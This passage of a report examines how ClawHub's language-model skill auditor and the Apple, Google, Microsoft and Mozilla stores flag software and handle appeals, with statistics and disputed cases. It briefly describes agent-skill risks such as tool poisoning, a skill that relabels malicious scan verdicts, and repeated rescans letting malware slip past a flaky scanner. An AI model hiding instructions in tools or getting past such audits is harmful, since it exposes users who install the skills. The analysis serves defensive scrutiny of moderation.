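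Individual mistakes are easier to find. ClawScan labelled one documentation skill clean even though its summary listed the skill's files as missing from the folder it was meant to inspect. It reported low confidence, but the label was the same one it gives to clean skills whose files it has read. Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May, and at least one had passed the automated audit. These errors favoured the publisher. There is no comparable collection of skills that ClawScan wrongly labelled suspicious, perhaps because security companies have less reason to look for them.

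### Two skills with the same risk score

Skills with higher SkillSpector scores tend to get worse verdicts from ClawScan. The average score was 22.1 for clean skills and 59.3 for suspicious ones. This correlation is weak evidence that either tool is right, because ClawScan reads SkillSpector's report before deciding, and both rely on language models that may miss the same problems. Skills with the same score can also get different verdicts. SkillSpector gave its maximum score of 100 to a skill that controls Roku television devices and to one that downloads a user's meeting notes, but ClawScan called the first suspicious and the second clean.

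The publisher of the Roku skill is a known OpenClaw maintainer, and Koc and colleagues consider the skill genuine. VirusTotal and static analysis found nothing wrong with the version in the dataset. ClawHub's *roku* audit page lists ten SkillSpector findings, some with alarming names for modest faults. Two appear under "Dangerous Code Execution" because a script takes the name of a remote-control button and runs the function with that name. SkillSpector rated both low severity.

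The more serious finding is that the skill contains a script that accepts commands through the messaging service Telegram, which the skill's description does not mention. Someone who installs the skill to change channels may not expect that anyone who controls a Telegram bot could change them too. SkillSpector filed this under "MCP Tool Poisoning", which usually means malicious instructions hidden in a tool's description. A publisher who saw only the category could reasonably think the finding was wrong, although its text describes a fault that is easy to check.

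An audit of an earlier version, from about the start of May, was more specific. ClawHub named the Telegram script and the access token it needed, and noted that the listing installed a package for one programming language while the bundled files used another. The publisher could respond by documenting the Telegram feature or deleting the script. So if the rule is about disclosure, the verdict doesn't look like a false positive, although "suspicious" is a harsh word for incomplete documentation.

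The meeting-notes skill handles more sensitive information. It downloads meeting transcripts using the login token that the Granola app stores on the user's computer, then saves the transcripts as ordinary files. The user can schedule it to do this every six hours. ClawHub's *Granola Meeting Transcripts* (2026) describes the use of the token as "disclosed and purpose-aligned". A thief could write an equally candid description, so disclosure alone is limited evidence of good faith. VirusTotal's explanation, which ClawHub also displays, includes the more useful fact that the skill connects only to Granola's own server.

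The wider data show a similar pattern. SkillSpector warned of possible "data exfiltration", meaning that data leaves the user's machine, in 2,192 skills, and ClawScan judged 1,196 of them clean. The warning applies to 2.9% of clean skills and 3.9% of suspicious ones. Koc and colleagues write that it is slightly more common among clean skills, but that is true only of the raw counts, because there are many more clean skills. Warnings about dangerous code execution separate the two groups much better, applying to 0.7% of clean skills and 5.2% of suspicious ones.

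A skill can be labelled malicious even if it discloses what it does. ClawScan gave that label to a browser-automation skill that openly advertised ways to get past CAPTCHAs and other defences against bots. Koc and colleagues defend the verdict, arguing that a registry may refuse to distribute tools designed for abuse even if they don't harm the person who installs them. The skill's publisher could hardly dispute the facts and would have to argue that the rule is wrong or doesn't apply. But users may take "malicious" to mean that the skill would attack their own computers.

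### What publishers and the public see

ClawHub now shows the public a status (Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious) and a separate risk level. "Pending" and "Error" cover audits that haven't finished or couldn't be completed. The current labels are softer than the earlier ones. Around the start of May, for example, the Roku listing had a banner that read "Skill flagged — suspicious patterns detected".

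The public labels don't correspond neatly to the three verdicts in the dataset. The meeting-notes skill had the label "Review" on 10 May, but its verdict in the dataset three weeks later was "clean". ClawScan may have changed its verdict in between. Or "Review" may be compatible with a clean verdict, which seems plausible because OpenClaw reserves "Pass" for skills with no visible issue above low risk. If so, a user can't tell from "Review" alone whether ClawScan found a fault in the skill or only found that it had a lot of power.

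The findings are more informative than the label. Each usually explains what the problem means for the user and why ClawScan raised it, quotes the relevant part of the skill, and recommends a remedy. For example, ClawHub's *Skill Review* (2026) covers a skill that collects scan results from ClawHub and presents them in a report. ClawScan found that the skill could replace "Suspicious" or "Malicious" with "Acknowledged" for products on a built-in list, and that SKILL.md didn't mention this. The finding quotes the sentence that describes the replacement and recommends showing the original result as well. The publisher can check the quotation and dispute the interpretation. By contrast, the Google Play notice about undisclosed image uploads never identified the code that supposedly uploaded them.

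But the public page doesn't include everything that may have influenced the verdict. ClawHub hides low-confidence findings to keep the page short. As of July, OpenClaw also treated the static-analysis results as internal context for ClawScan and didn't give them a separate section. ClawHub used to disclose which model made the decision. ClawHub's *Ai Security Audit* (2026), from March, names GPT-5-mini and gives its confidence as "medium", but the meeting-notes audit from May contains neither detail. These details can be useful to publishers because a low-confidence verdict, or one from an older model, may be more worth rechecking.

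Publishers get some information that the public doesn't. They can download the scan results for a version marked malicious, and OpenClaw also lets them see diagnostics for their own hidden listings. ClawHub can lift a hold if it confirms a false positive, and it has offered rescans and appeals.

Some account sanctions are also automatic. OpenClaw has said that it used VirusTotal's results to automatically ban publishers of known malware. It also checks publishers daily for signs of abuse and can automatically warn those above a certain threshold. If a publisher is still above the threshold at the first check after the warning's deadline, ClawHub may act against the account without a human decision. OpenClaw's guidance doesn't explain what counts towards the threshold, so a warned publisher may not know what to correct before the deadline.

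### Other skill and tool directories

Several other directories list apps and connectors that link AI assistants to outside services. The MCP Registry covers servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. As of late 2025, the registry verified that publishers controlled the names they used, but left security scanning to the package registries that hosted the code and to other catalogues that drew on its listings. OpenAI told developers of ChatGPT apps that it might use automated scans or manual reviews, and that rejected developers would receive feedback and might be able to appeal. Anthropic reviewed submissions to its connector directory against a published policy. These arrangements were more like an app store's than like ClawHub's.

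The skill directory skills.sh displays verdicts from outside security companies. One of them, Snyk, failed a skill listed as "clawhub", mainly because the skill told users to download and run a password-protected file from an unfamiliar source, a common way to spread malware (skills.sh, *clawhub*, 2026). The audit includes the file's address, so a publisher with an innocent explanation would know which file to explain.

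Outside auditors can disagree too. On 16 April 2026, two of them assessed edgeone-clawscan, a security-checking skill that sends information about a user's installed extensions to Tencent. Gen Agent Trust Hub passed it as safe, and skills.sh's *edgeone-clawscan* (2026) records that the skill disclosed this transfer and let users turn it off. Snyk gave it a warning and a medium risk rating. According to skills.sh, Snyk was concerned that outside content could influence the agent, because the skill relied on answers from Tencent's servers to judge other skills. ClawHub's *EdgeOne ClawScan* audit of a skill with the same name raised the concern that the skill asks to store a lasting instruction affecting future installations in every project.

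All three observations could be correct, because the auditors seem to disagree mainly about which risks deserve a warning. Users who see both verdicts on skills.sh can at least judge the warning in context.

Numerical ratings don't necessarily make a verdict easier to contest. A third auditor, Socket, gave another Tencent security skill a warning with 87% confidence and 74% severity. In skills.sh's *aig-scanner* (2026), Socket calls the skill a "legitimate but high-risk security tool rather than malware". The publisher can respond to that description, but can do little to contest the 74% severity rating without knowing how Socket calculated it. A publisher who disputes several auditors' verdicts may also have to persuade each security company separately, because skills.sh only displays the verdicts.

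## How do the platforms' own appeals work, and how often do they succeed?

Apple and Google let developers appeal rejections, removals and account terminations. ClawHub now mostly tells publishers to change a skill and upload it again. Published success rates for appeals range from 1.6% to 32%. Both figures come from Apple, and much of the gap probably reflects what Apple counts rather than how it treats developers.

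### Apple's appeals, petitions and complaints

After Apple rejects an app, the developer can reply to the reviewer and, if that fails, file an appeal arguing that Apple misunderstood the app or reviewed it unfairly. A developer who thinks the rule itself is wrong can suggest a change to the guidelines. Apple lists these options in its *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*, which it publishes under the EU's platform-to-business (P2B) Regulation. This law gives businesses that sell through online platforms the right to be given reasons for decisions, to complain and to seek mediation.

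A developer whose account Apple terminates can petition the App Review Board, Apple's internal appeal body. Apple's *Redress Rights in Connection with the European Union Digital Services Act* tells petitioners to give specific reasons for reinstatement and to describe the improvements they plan to make. These instructions are designed for developers who broke a rule, but a developer whose account Apple closed by mistake has to follow them too, despite having nothing to improve.

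Apple also has a platform-to-business (P2B) complaint form for anything it does that directly affects an app's distribution in the region where the developer is established. But if Apple removed the app over an intellectual property claim, it tells the developer to contact the claimant, who must then confirm to Apple that the matter is settled or the claim withdrawn. This may clear up a misunderstanding, but a developer facing a false claim has to ask the person who made it for help.

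EU users have at least six months to complain after they learn of a decision. In Apple's *Independent Audit on the App Store* (2025), Ernst & Young checked this for June 2024 to May 2025 and found that users could complain electronically and for free. The complaint portal didn't require an Apple account, so developers who had lost theirs could still use it. Apple can stop processing a person's complaints for 90 days if they keep sending clearly unfounded ones, but it hadn't identified anyone who did.

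Apple's App Review Board investigates the appeals. EU law doesn't allow software alone to decide them, and the auditors concluded from a sampled appeal that people had made the decision, though this doesn't show that those people were new to the case. Apple says its review specialists can escalate issues to the Board during ongoing checks of published apps, so the Board may sometimes hear an appeal against a decision it helped make.

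Developers may also wait longer than the audit suggests. The auditors treated a complaint as timely if Apple handled it within four days, and they found no material deviations. But Apple reported a median of 15 days across all its EU complaint systems for January to June 2025, five months of which overlap with the audit. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the auditors tested samples and may have measured from a different starting point. P2B complaints were much quicker, averaging 3.96 days in the year to July 2025.

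Apps can be offline throughout this time, so even a developer who wins after three weeks may have lost three weeks of new customers. Apple may also remove apps before it closes the developer's account. In *Pending Termination Notice*, a developer describes how Apple removed all of a small studio's apps, including one that was gaining about 15,000 downloads a day. The notice of 11 October 2025 described the account's termination as still pending. Apple's P2B reports support this part of the story, because they mention developers "flagged for termination, but not yet terminated" whose apps Apple later restored.

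### Google Play and the extension marketplaces

Google allows one appeal per account termination. Until this year there was no deadline, but under Google's *Account termination appeal time limit*, developers whose accounts it closes on or after 28 January 2026 have 180 days to appeal. Those who lost their accounts earlier had until 27 July.

Google justifies the 180-day limit by saying that nearly all successful appeals are resolved within six months. Even if that is true, it doesn't help a developer whose best evidence turns up later, for example when the supplier of an advertising library admits that its code caused the violation. The limit is also slightly shorter than the six months that EU users have to complain. Counting from 28 January, 180 days end on 27 July, one day before the six months do, and for some starting dates the gap is four days. Google's notice mentions no exception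 for the EU.

Google allows only one formal appeal, but a developer who files near the deadline and loses gets another 30 days to reply with new information, which Google will review. Appealing before finding out what Google thinks the account did is still risky, because a vague appeal may use up the only formal chance.

Google (2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens after a developer files an appeal, in commitments it made to the UK's competition regulator. The notice of a decision links to an appeal form. Google replies with a case number and an expected response time, then passes the case to a reviewer who has relevant expertise and took no part in the first decision. The reviewer first checks whether the violation happened. If not, Google reverses the decision without further action from the developer. Otherwise, the reviewer considers whether the penalty was appropriate,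 given the severity of the violation, the developer's history and the information in the appeal.

This design is good because a developer can win by showing either that the facts are wrong or that the penalty is too harsh. Google also promises not to treat UK developers worse solely because they complained. Google may follow the same steps elsewhere, but its promise of a new reviewer is to UK developers.

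Winning an appeal doesn't always restore the app immediately. Where necessary, the reviewer sends instructions for republishing the app or reinstating the account, which implies that the app stays down until then. If only an update was rejected, users keep the previous version while the developer appeals.

Extension marketplaces had simpler arrangements as of 2025. Developers could appeal a Chrome Web Store rejection or removal to Google's support team. Mozilla included instructions for responding or appealing in its decision emails, and publishers on Microsoft's Visual Studio Code Marketplace could raise objections with its support staff. The Google figures below don't cover extensions, because Google's EU report for its largest services includes Google Play but not the Chrome Web Store.

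### ClawHub: from rescans to new versions

In May 2026, a publisher who thought ClawHub had wrongly held or flagged a skill could request a rescan with a one-line command, according to OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*. The publisher might also be able to appeal moderated content by explaining what had changed or why the flag was wrong. OpenClaw said it aimed to give publishers "a recovery path for false positives".

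By November, OpenClaw was telling publishers whose versions were marked malicious to fix them and upload new versions instead. It still has an appeal form, but directs people to it when a ban or disabled account prevents them from signing in or using the command-line tools. Its moderation guidance no longer mentions rescans, so a publisher following it wouldn't know about the rescan command, which may still work.

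ClawHub can lift a moderation hold after confirming a false positive, but the guidance doesn't explain how a publisher can request a check. During a hold, ClawHub may hide the existing listing, and new uploads may start out hidden. A publisher who fixes the skill might therefore have to wait for a review.

OpenClaw gives no deadline or response time for account appeals and doesn't specify who reads them. It does say that ClawHub staff review the evidence in disputes over who owns a brand or organisation name. A publisher disputing a name therefore has a firmer promise of human review than one whose harmless skill was judged malicious.

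Restoring the rescan command to the guidance would not fill this gap. A rescan runs the same tools on the same files, so if the model misinterpreted a sentence the first time, it will probably do so again. The publisher can't explain the mistake, because the command accepts only the skill's name. ClawScan also takes a skill's moderation history as input, so the disputed flag could count against the skill in the rescan.

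A language model's verdicts vary somewhat from one run to the next, so some rescans would succeed. Suppose ClawScan has wrongly labelled 100 harmless skills malicious. It gets 80 of them wrong every time, and for the other 20 it is equally likely to reach either verdict. A rescan would clear about 10 of the 100. A separate reviewer who judged nine out of ten harmless skills correctly, and whose mistakes were unrelated to ClawScan's, would clear about 90.

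Unlimited rescans would also help attackers. If a malicious skill had a one-in-ten chance of passing each scan, and each result were independent, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts would be

*1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41*

A registry therefore has good reason to limit rescans, but less reason to refuse an appeal in which the publisher must supply evidence and someone checks it.

Rescans are more useful when something has changed since the first verdict, for example if an antivirus company has corrected a false detection or OpenClaw has replaced the model, as it had by the end of May. Even then, the publisher gets another automated verdict, not a reply to their argument. Uploading an unchanged skill under a new version number would probably have much the same effect.

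### What Apple and Google report

OpenClaw's guidance includes no figures for appeals, but Apple publishes several sets. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* covers app removals and developer accounts worldwide, and its P2B reports cover complaints under the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation. Apple's EU figures for January to June 2026 come from PPC Land's account of the report Apple published in August. The Google Play figures come from Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025).

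| Appeals counted | Number | Decisions changed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, EU, January–June 2026: removal or reduced visibility | 828 | 236 fully, 32 partly | 32% |
| Apple, EU, January–June 2026: suspension or termination | 370 | 8 | 2.2% |
| Apple, EU, January–June 2025: all complaints decided | 1,003 | 179 | 18% |
| Apple, P2B complaints, July 2024–July 2025 | 48 | 5 | 10% |
| Apple, worldwide, 2025: app removals | 26,305 | 423 | 1.6% |
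| Apple, worldwide, 2025: developer account terminations | 10,127 | 499 | 4.9% |
| Google Play, EU, January–June 2025: complaints upheld or reversed | 24,692 | 7,179 | 29% |

Many of the complaints behind the 32% figure probably weren't about apps, so it may not show how likely a developer is to get a removed app restored. Apple restored 423 apps after appeals worldwide in 2025, or about 212 every six months. In the EU alone, it changed 268 decisions on removal or visibility in the first half of 2026. Unless restorations rose sharply, many of those 268 decisions must have concerned something else. They most likely concerned customer reviews, since Apple removes millions of them and counts complaints about them in its EU figures.

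The 2.2% for suspensions and terminations has a similar problem. Apple closed 3.6 million accounts in those six months but only 193,035 developer accounts worldwide in all of 2025, so nearly all of the 3.6 million must have belonged to customers or advertisers. The 370 people who complained may include a larger share of developers, who have more to lose, but Apple doesn't report developers separately. The median wait for all 370 was 503 hours, or about three weeks.

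The EU figures also don't show that appeals became more successful between 2025 and 2026. The 18% for 2025 covers all types of complaint, including those about reviews, advertisements and reports of illegal content, and excludes 334 complaints still pending at the end of June. If Apple's 2026 figures include pending cases in the number received, the 32% and 2.2% will be lower than the final rates.

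The worldwide figures are a better guide for developers. Apple says most appeals fail because most appealed removals involve illegality or fraud. The success rate for app appeals was also 1.6% in 2024, when Apple restored 421 apps after 26,224 appeals, according to AppleInsider's *Millions of apps were denied by Apple in 2024 amid fraud crackdown*. Apple reinstated 225 developer accounts after 8,132 appeals that year, or 2.8% (iClarified, 2025), and the rate rose to 4.9% a year later.

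Apple's worldwide report has no equivalent figure for rejections, the judgment developers are most likely to face. In 2025 Apple approved 387,087 submissions after an earlier rejection, but that total doesn't distinguish developers who persuaded Apple that it was wrong from those who changed the app.

Google partly makes this distinction in its figures. It received 32,750 complaints about Google Play and classed 8,276 outcomes as "decision omitted", which includes withdrawn complaints, those that needed no decision and cases in which the creator fixed the problem. The reversal rate falls from 29% to 22% when these are included. Google counts complaints about advertisements separately, but the Google Play total covers users as well as creators, and complaints about the closure of whole Google accounts are in another category.

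Google's median time to deal with a complaint was under a day, which helps developers whose software was removed by mistake. UK developers should get more specific figures by 31 March 2027, when Google is due to report how many app-review appeals it received and what proportion of decisions it reversed.

### Reversals that follow a fix

Even among developers' appeals, a reversal doesn't always mean the platform made a mistake. Apple's P2B reports are unusual in giving a reason for each reversal. Between July 2020 and July 2025, Apple received 211 P2B complaints and reversed 22 decisions, about 10%.

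Only five of the 22 followed an investigation that found evidence in the developer's favour. Two more followed clarifying or supplementary information. In 12 cases the developer fixed the app, submitted an improvement plan or settled an intellectual property dispute. In the other three, all in the latest year, the developer "submitted information to address" a violation, which could mean a correction or an explanation.

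Apple corrected its own mistake in about 2.4% of complaints if only the five investigations involved mistakes by Apple, and in under 5% if the two clarifications and three unclear cases did too. The counts are small, and Apple itself assigned the reasons. An innocent developer may also offer an improvement plan because it seems the quickest way back into the store, and Apple would then record that the developer had fixed a problem when the error was Apple's.

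### Why a 32% reversal rate is not a 32% error rate

A reversal rate depends on who chooses to appeal. Developers who have done nothing wrong have good reason to appeal, but some may not because they don't expect a fair hearing. Fraudsters may appeal even though they usually lose, since an appeal takes little effort and might work.

The effect can be large. Imagine two stores that each remove 10,000 apps and decide every appeal correctly:

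| | Store A | Store B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken removals | 200 | 5,000 |
| Appeals against mistaken removals | 80 | 80 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 170 | 170 |
| Reversal rate | 80 ÷ 250 = 32% | 80 ÷ 250 = 32% |
| Error rate | 2% | 50% |

In Store A, 40% of developers appeal when the store mistakenly removes their software, compared with only 1.6% in Store B, perhaps because Store B's notices are vague or its appeal form is hard to find. Store B makes 25 times as many mistakes, but anyone who saw only the appeals would think the two stores were equally accurate.

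In general, let *e* be the share of decisions that are mistaken, *a* the share of mistaken decisions that people appeal, and *b* the share of correct decisions that people appeal. If every appeal reaches the right result, the reversal rate is

*R = ea ÷ (ea + (1 − e)b)*

Apple and Google publish enough data to calculate some versions of *R*, but not *a* or *b*, so nobody outside the companies can calculate *e*. Real appeals also reach wrong decisions. If the second reviewer tends to confirm the first decision, *R* falls even though just as many first decisions were wrong.

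A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that the original decisions were accurate, and a high one may be a good sign if it means that developers with sound cases know how to appeal. Comparisons between platforms need the same caution. The European Commission has reported that 30% of 165 million internal appeals across online platforms led to reversals in about two years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*. Apple's 32% is close to that, but the Commission's total includes social media and online marketplaces, where the decisions and the people appealing may be very different.

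Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Apple removed 82,509 apps in 2024 and 166,899 in 2025, but the number of appeals hardly changed. The extra removals may have been mostly of fraudulent or abandoned apps whose developers saw no point in appealing, since Apple removed many more apps for fraud and more in its cleanup of outdated ones. But the figures would look the same if honest developers had become less willing to appeal.

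## What do documented disputes show?

Unlike appeal totals, developers' own accounts can show how a particular mistake happened and what it took to correct it, especially when the platform has replied in public. Microsoft and Mozilla have both replied publicly and admitted they were wrong.

### Two mistakes that the platforms admitted

Material Theme changes the colours of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. It had nearly 4 million installs when Microsoft removed it from the editor's marketplace on 26 February 2025, deleted it from users' computers and banned its developer, Mattia Astorino. According to SC Media's *Microsoft restores VS Code theme flagged as malicious*, the ban removed all his extensions, which had more than 13 million installs in total.

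Two outside security researchers, Amit Assaraf and Itay Kruk, had reported the theme as malicious. A member of Microsoft's team wrote on a public forum that the company's own researchers had confirmed the report and found more suspicious code. Microsoft's published reason was that the theme had "heavily obfuscated code", which is deliberately made hard to read, and a component that could start other programs.

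Both are warning signs, since a colour theme has little need for either, but both can have innocent explanations. Huli (2025), in *VS Code Material Theme is Not a Malware*, suggests that Astorino hid the code because he was planning a paid version. Someone who unpacked the code reported that the component only ran a build script, though Huli had not checked this.

Astorino says Microsoft never notified him of the ban or asked for the readable source code. He blamed an outdated library that he said he could have replaced "in 30 seconds". According to *From true VSCODE source*, the ban locked him out of the marketplace panel he would have used to contact Microsoft, so he complained on GitHub, a public site for software projects.

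On 12 March Microsoft apologised and confirmed that it had restored the account. Scott Hanselman, a vice-president, wrote that the themes had set off several malware indicators inside Microsoft and that "our investigation came to the wrong conclusion". Both the software and the people who were supposed to check its warnings contributed to the mistake.

Assaraf didn't entirely agree that it was a mistake: he maintained that the theme had contained malicious code, but accepted that Astorino had meant no harm. Koi (2025), the security company that published the research, wrote that Astorino had removed a "malicious dependency" before his return. Microsoft called the extensions safe, and as of mid-March Huli had seen no evidence for the researchers' claim. In June, Microsoft (2025) advised publishers that obfuscated code, particularly in themes, makes a false positive more likely.

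Mozilla's mistake was easier to check. In early September 2024, according to Neowin, it flagged every version of uBlock Origin Lite, a simpler edition of a popular ad blocker. gHacks' *Mozilla's massive lapse in judgement causes clash with uBlock Origin developer* (2024) reports that Mozilla said the extension collected data without asking for consent, contained machine-generated code and had no privacy policy. The developer, Raymond Hill, replied that it collected no data, contained no machine-generated code and had a privacy policy. Mozilla disabled every version except the first, so the only copy left in its store was an outdated one it had flagged for the same reasons.

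Hill refused to appeal because he had no time or motivation for "this nonsense". Mozilla wrote to him anyway, admitted that its decision was incorrect, apologised and restored the extension, all within a month of the first flag. But Hill had already decided to distribute the extension himself, and he withdrew it from Mozilla's store.

A human reviewer probably made this mistake. According to Extension Workshop's *What does review rejection mean to users?*, Mozilla emails developers an explanation when a human review leads to a rejection. It is unclear how a reviewer would have missed the available privacy policy.

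### Two reversals without an admission

Nextcloud makes software for storing and sharing files. In September 2024 Google refused an update to its Android app, which had permission to read and write every type of file on a phone. Google told the company to give up that permission or use one of two alternatives. Nextcloud objected that neither alternative would work, because one is for sharing files with other apps and the other covers only media files. It appealed several times and says it received only "the same copy-and-paste answers or links to documentation". Because it had bug fixes to publish, it eventually released a version that could upload only photos and videos.

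This notice clearly stated what Google wanted, but Nextcloud couldn't get an answer to its argument that the alternatives were unsuitable. Google's side of the dispute is known mainly from Nextcloud, which says that Google cited security. Access to every file is a powerful permission, and a store has good reason to limit it. Nextcloud countered that it had held the permission since 2011 and that some of Google's own apps still had it, and it accused Google of favouring its own products. Neither the refusal nor its reversal proves that motive.

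On 15 May 2025, after Nextcloud had published its complaint, Google offered to restore the permission it had refused about eight months earlier. TechRadar's *Google backs down and restores Nextcloud app permission* also reported the change. In the meantime, Nextcloud had kept full uploads in its version on F-Droid, an alternative Android store, but didn't expect most of its roughly one million Google Play users to switch.

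Apple's removal of the messaging app Telegram is a different kind of dispute, because both companies agree that someone had posted prohibited material. The app disappeared from the App Store without explanation on the night of 3 August 2026. *Telegram briefly pulled from the App Store over child sexual abuse material* (9to5Mac, 2026) quotes a statement in which Apple said that its review had found child sexual abuse material and that it restored the app after Telegram removed the content and banned the user. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, said the listing was back within hours (PPC Land, 2026).

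Durov complained that Apple had acted before contacting Telegram. In the account quoted in Tsai's *Telegram Temporarily Removed for CSAM* (2026), he says that an extortionist inserted the material by editing an old message in a group chat, where members were unlikely to see it. He says that such extortionists demand money from group owners and use automated accounts to plant illegal content and report it to Apple. Apple had not commented on that claim when MacRumors published *Telegram CEO Says Extortionist Manipulated Apple Into App Store Removal* (2026).

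The dispute is therefore about whether Apple should have removed an app with more than a billion users because of one user's post, and whether it should have contacted Telegram first. Apple had also removed Telegram's apps before alerting the developer in 2018, when, according to NDTV, an Apple executive wrote that the store's team had verified illegal content in them. The urgency is understandable with material of this kind. But Tsai, a Mac developer who collects such cases on his blog, points out that people who had already installed Telegram still had it after the removal. Only Telegram's ban on the user kept them from seeing the content.

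### Closed accounts

Raya Games, a British company whose games had more than a million downloads, lost its Google Play account in early 2022. A developer had left the company in March 2019 and lost most permissions on its account, according to a copy of the Android Police article *Google terminated a company's Play Store account* on theinternetzonexyz (2022). In December 2021 Google closed that person's own account for "multiple policy violations", and less than two months later it closed the company's.

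In its notice, Google cited earlier violations by this account or associated ones, so the former employee was probably the link. Google suspended the owner's personal account on 4 February and closed a second company account on 10 March. On 13 March, it rejected the company's first appeal after 46 days, with what looked like a template reply. It later reinstated the company.

Google has reason to look for such links, since a banned developer could otherwise keep operating through a colleague's account. The former employee also seems to have kept a few permissions. But a link to someone who left almost three years earlier is weak evidence against a company, and Raya Games could hardly rebut it if Google didn't explain it.

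Viktor Seraleev had a similar difficulty with Apple and a worse result. In *Developer Accounts Removed*, Tsai (2026) quotes him as saying that Apple removed his app Reely on 21 August 2023, while reviewing an update. Apple cited a clause of its developer agreement, but Seraleev says it didn't specify which of his apps was at fault, or whether the problem was manipulated reviews or a payment screen. He suspects that someone bought fake reviews to get his apps removed. Apple rejected his appeal, closed his developer account and told him the decision was final.

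Other accounts become unusable for reasons that may be unrelated to any rule. In April 2025, developer Dave DeLong heard of four people whom Apple had locked out of their accounts within 24 hours. Two days later, he reported that everyone he knew of had regained access with help from Apple staff (Tsai, 2025, *Locked Out of Apple Developer Accounts*). A technical fault could explain the lockouts as well as a mistaken judgment could.

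A routine check can also take apps out of a store. Tsai (2026), in *EU Trader Status PSA*, quotes Ivan Mir, a developer who updated his trader information for Apple's EU stores. Apple removed his apps from every EU storefront while the update was in review. Mir adds that other developers have reported waits of up to two months. Because the review is unfinished, he seems to have no adverse decision to appeal.

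### A skill flagged after its code had gone

Clawsy is a Mac app that lets an OpenClaw agent take screenshots and read the clipboard. Its skill on ClawHub originally included scripts that changed OpenClaw's settings and restarted part of the software, and ClawHub flagged the skill as suspicious. The publisher, iret77, removed the scripts and published version 0.9.34, then complained on GitHub in *False positive* that the flag was still there. In the same complaint, iret77 calls the original flag understandable.

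The flag on Clawsy may have been correct even though the new version appeared to fix the original fault. The new version's instructions still told users to download an install script from GitHub and run it immediately, so a user who followed them would run much the same code as before. The publisher could also change that script at any time without uploading a new version to ClawHub. On another skill's page, ClawHub warned users not to run a similar command without inspecting the script first, and its reviewer may have applied the same standard to Clawsy.

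In a second complaint, about version 0.9.35, the publisher, iret77, describes a package with only two text files but adds that the missing components are "fetched at install time", so the same objection may apply. The two complaints have consecutive numbers on GitHub, which suggests they were filed close together, so ClawHub may not have finished checking the new version.

The publisher, iret77, does not quote a finding from ClawHub in either complaint. iret77 lists patterns "likely" to have triggered the flag, then cites an entry in the project's change log under which a clean VirusTotal rescan should clear an old flag. That rule suggests that outdated flags had been a problem. The rule would not have helped iret77 if the objection came from the language-model reviewer. Neither complaint shows a reply from OpenClaw.

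### Seventeen rejections in three months

Most public disputes involve a developer who thinks the platform was wrong. Caddora's *Seventeen store rejections in three months* (2026) is more useful as a record of ordinary rejections, because the solo developer who wrote it logged them whether or not they seemed fair. The developer, who builds apps with AI coding tools, received 13 rejections from Apple and four from Google between 22 August and 23 November 2026.

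Seven of Apple's 13 objections concerned the name, words or pictures in the store listing. For example, Apple objected to "Mac" in one app's name and subtitle, and 19 days later to "iPhone" in the name of another. It also rejected an app preview that promised "15 free translations", because a listing's pictures may not mention prices and Apple counts "free" as a price.

Two of the 17 were not review verdicts. One, counted among the seven listing problems, was an automatic refusal of a name that another app already had. The other was Google's requirement that some new apps have 12 testers for 14 days before release. Of the remaining 15, Apple issued 12 and Google issued three. Six of Apple's verdicts were about the listing.

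Most of the logged reasons are specific enough to act on, such as an iPhone app that didn't work properly on an iPad or a subscription price missing from the app itself. In most cases the developer fixed the fault and moved on. However, Google rejected one car app on 18 November because people could use it on a phone that was connected to the car, then rejected it again five days later because its car screen displayed an instruction to use the phone. Either Google missed the second fault the first time, or the developer introduced it while fixing the first.

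Apple's reviewers also seem to have missed some violations. On 18 November the developer found four references to prices or a free trial in a screenshot already live on the App Store. Apple had rejected other screenshots that month for this kind of fault.

The most serious dispute in the log began on 6 November, when Google suspended an Android app for "Deceptive Behavior" over one old screenshot of its payment screen. Google refused the first appeal, and the developer republished the app under a new name. On 26 November, with no publicity recorded in the log, Google accepted a later appeal and reduced the suspension to a removal. The developer still had to abandon the old listing, but no longer had a strike against the account, which holds several other apps.

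### Which failures recur

The table compares eight of these disputes.

| Dispute | What the developer learned | Software's part in the decision | Who changed the decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material Theme | No direct notice, by his account; a short public reason | Established, along with a human investigation | Microsoft | 2 weeks |
| uBlock Origin Lite | Three specific grounds, which Mozilla later withdrew | None known; probably a human decision | Mozilla, without an appeal | Under a month |
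| Nextcloud | Which permission to give up, and two alternatives | Unknown | Google, after several appeals | About 8 months |
| Telegram | Nothing before the removal, by its founder's account | Unknown | Apple, after Telegram removed the content | Hours |
| Raya Games | Past violations by its own or associated accounts | Suspected | Google | More than 6 weeks |
| Seraleev | A contract clause, but not which app | Unknown | Nobody | No reversal |
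| Clawsy | A "suspicious" flag | Established, since ClawHub automates its verdicts | Nobody, as far as the complaints show | No known reversal |
| Caddora's suspended app | The policy and the screenshot at fault | Unknown | Google, on a later appeal | 20 days |

Vague reasons did the most harm in the disputes over accounts. Raya Games and Seraleev each had to work out what conduct the platform was objecting to, and whose it was. Mozilla's reasons were wrong but specific, so Hill could answer all three in a short public post, and anyone could open the extension's files to check. Detailed reasons can help the developer and also help the platform find its own mistakes.

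Another recurring problem is that platforms act on information from outsiders before hearing from the developer. Microsoft did this with Material Theme and, if Durov's account is right, Apple did it with Telegram. If Microsoft had given Astorino a short deadline to reply before removing the theme, he could have supplied the readable code and might have avoided a two-week ban. Such a delay would be harder to justify for an extension that was actively stealing passwords. Even while removing the theme immediately, Microsoft could have contacted Astorino that day and publicly described the theme as under investigation, which Huli argues would have done less damage to his reputation.

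Raya Games is the only clear case here of guilt by association. Koi wrote that Microsoft had also removed other publishers connected to Astorino's real name, but Microsoft may have been enforcing its ban against the same person. According to Huli, Astorino had opened a new account and uploaded the theme again after its removal. Guilt by association probably affects more developers than one case suggests, since Google's policy is to close related accounts.

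There is less evidence that verdicts remain after the fault is fixed. Clawsy is the only example, and instructions still in the skill may have justified its flag.

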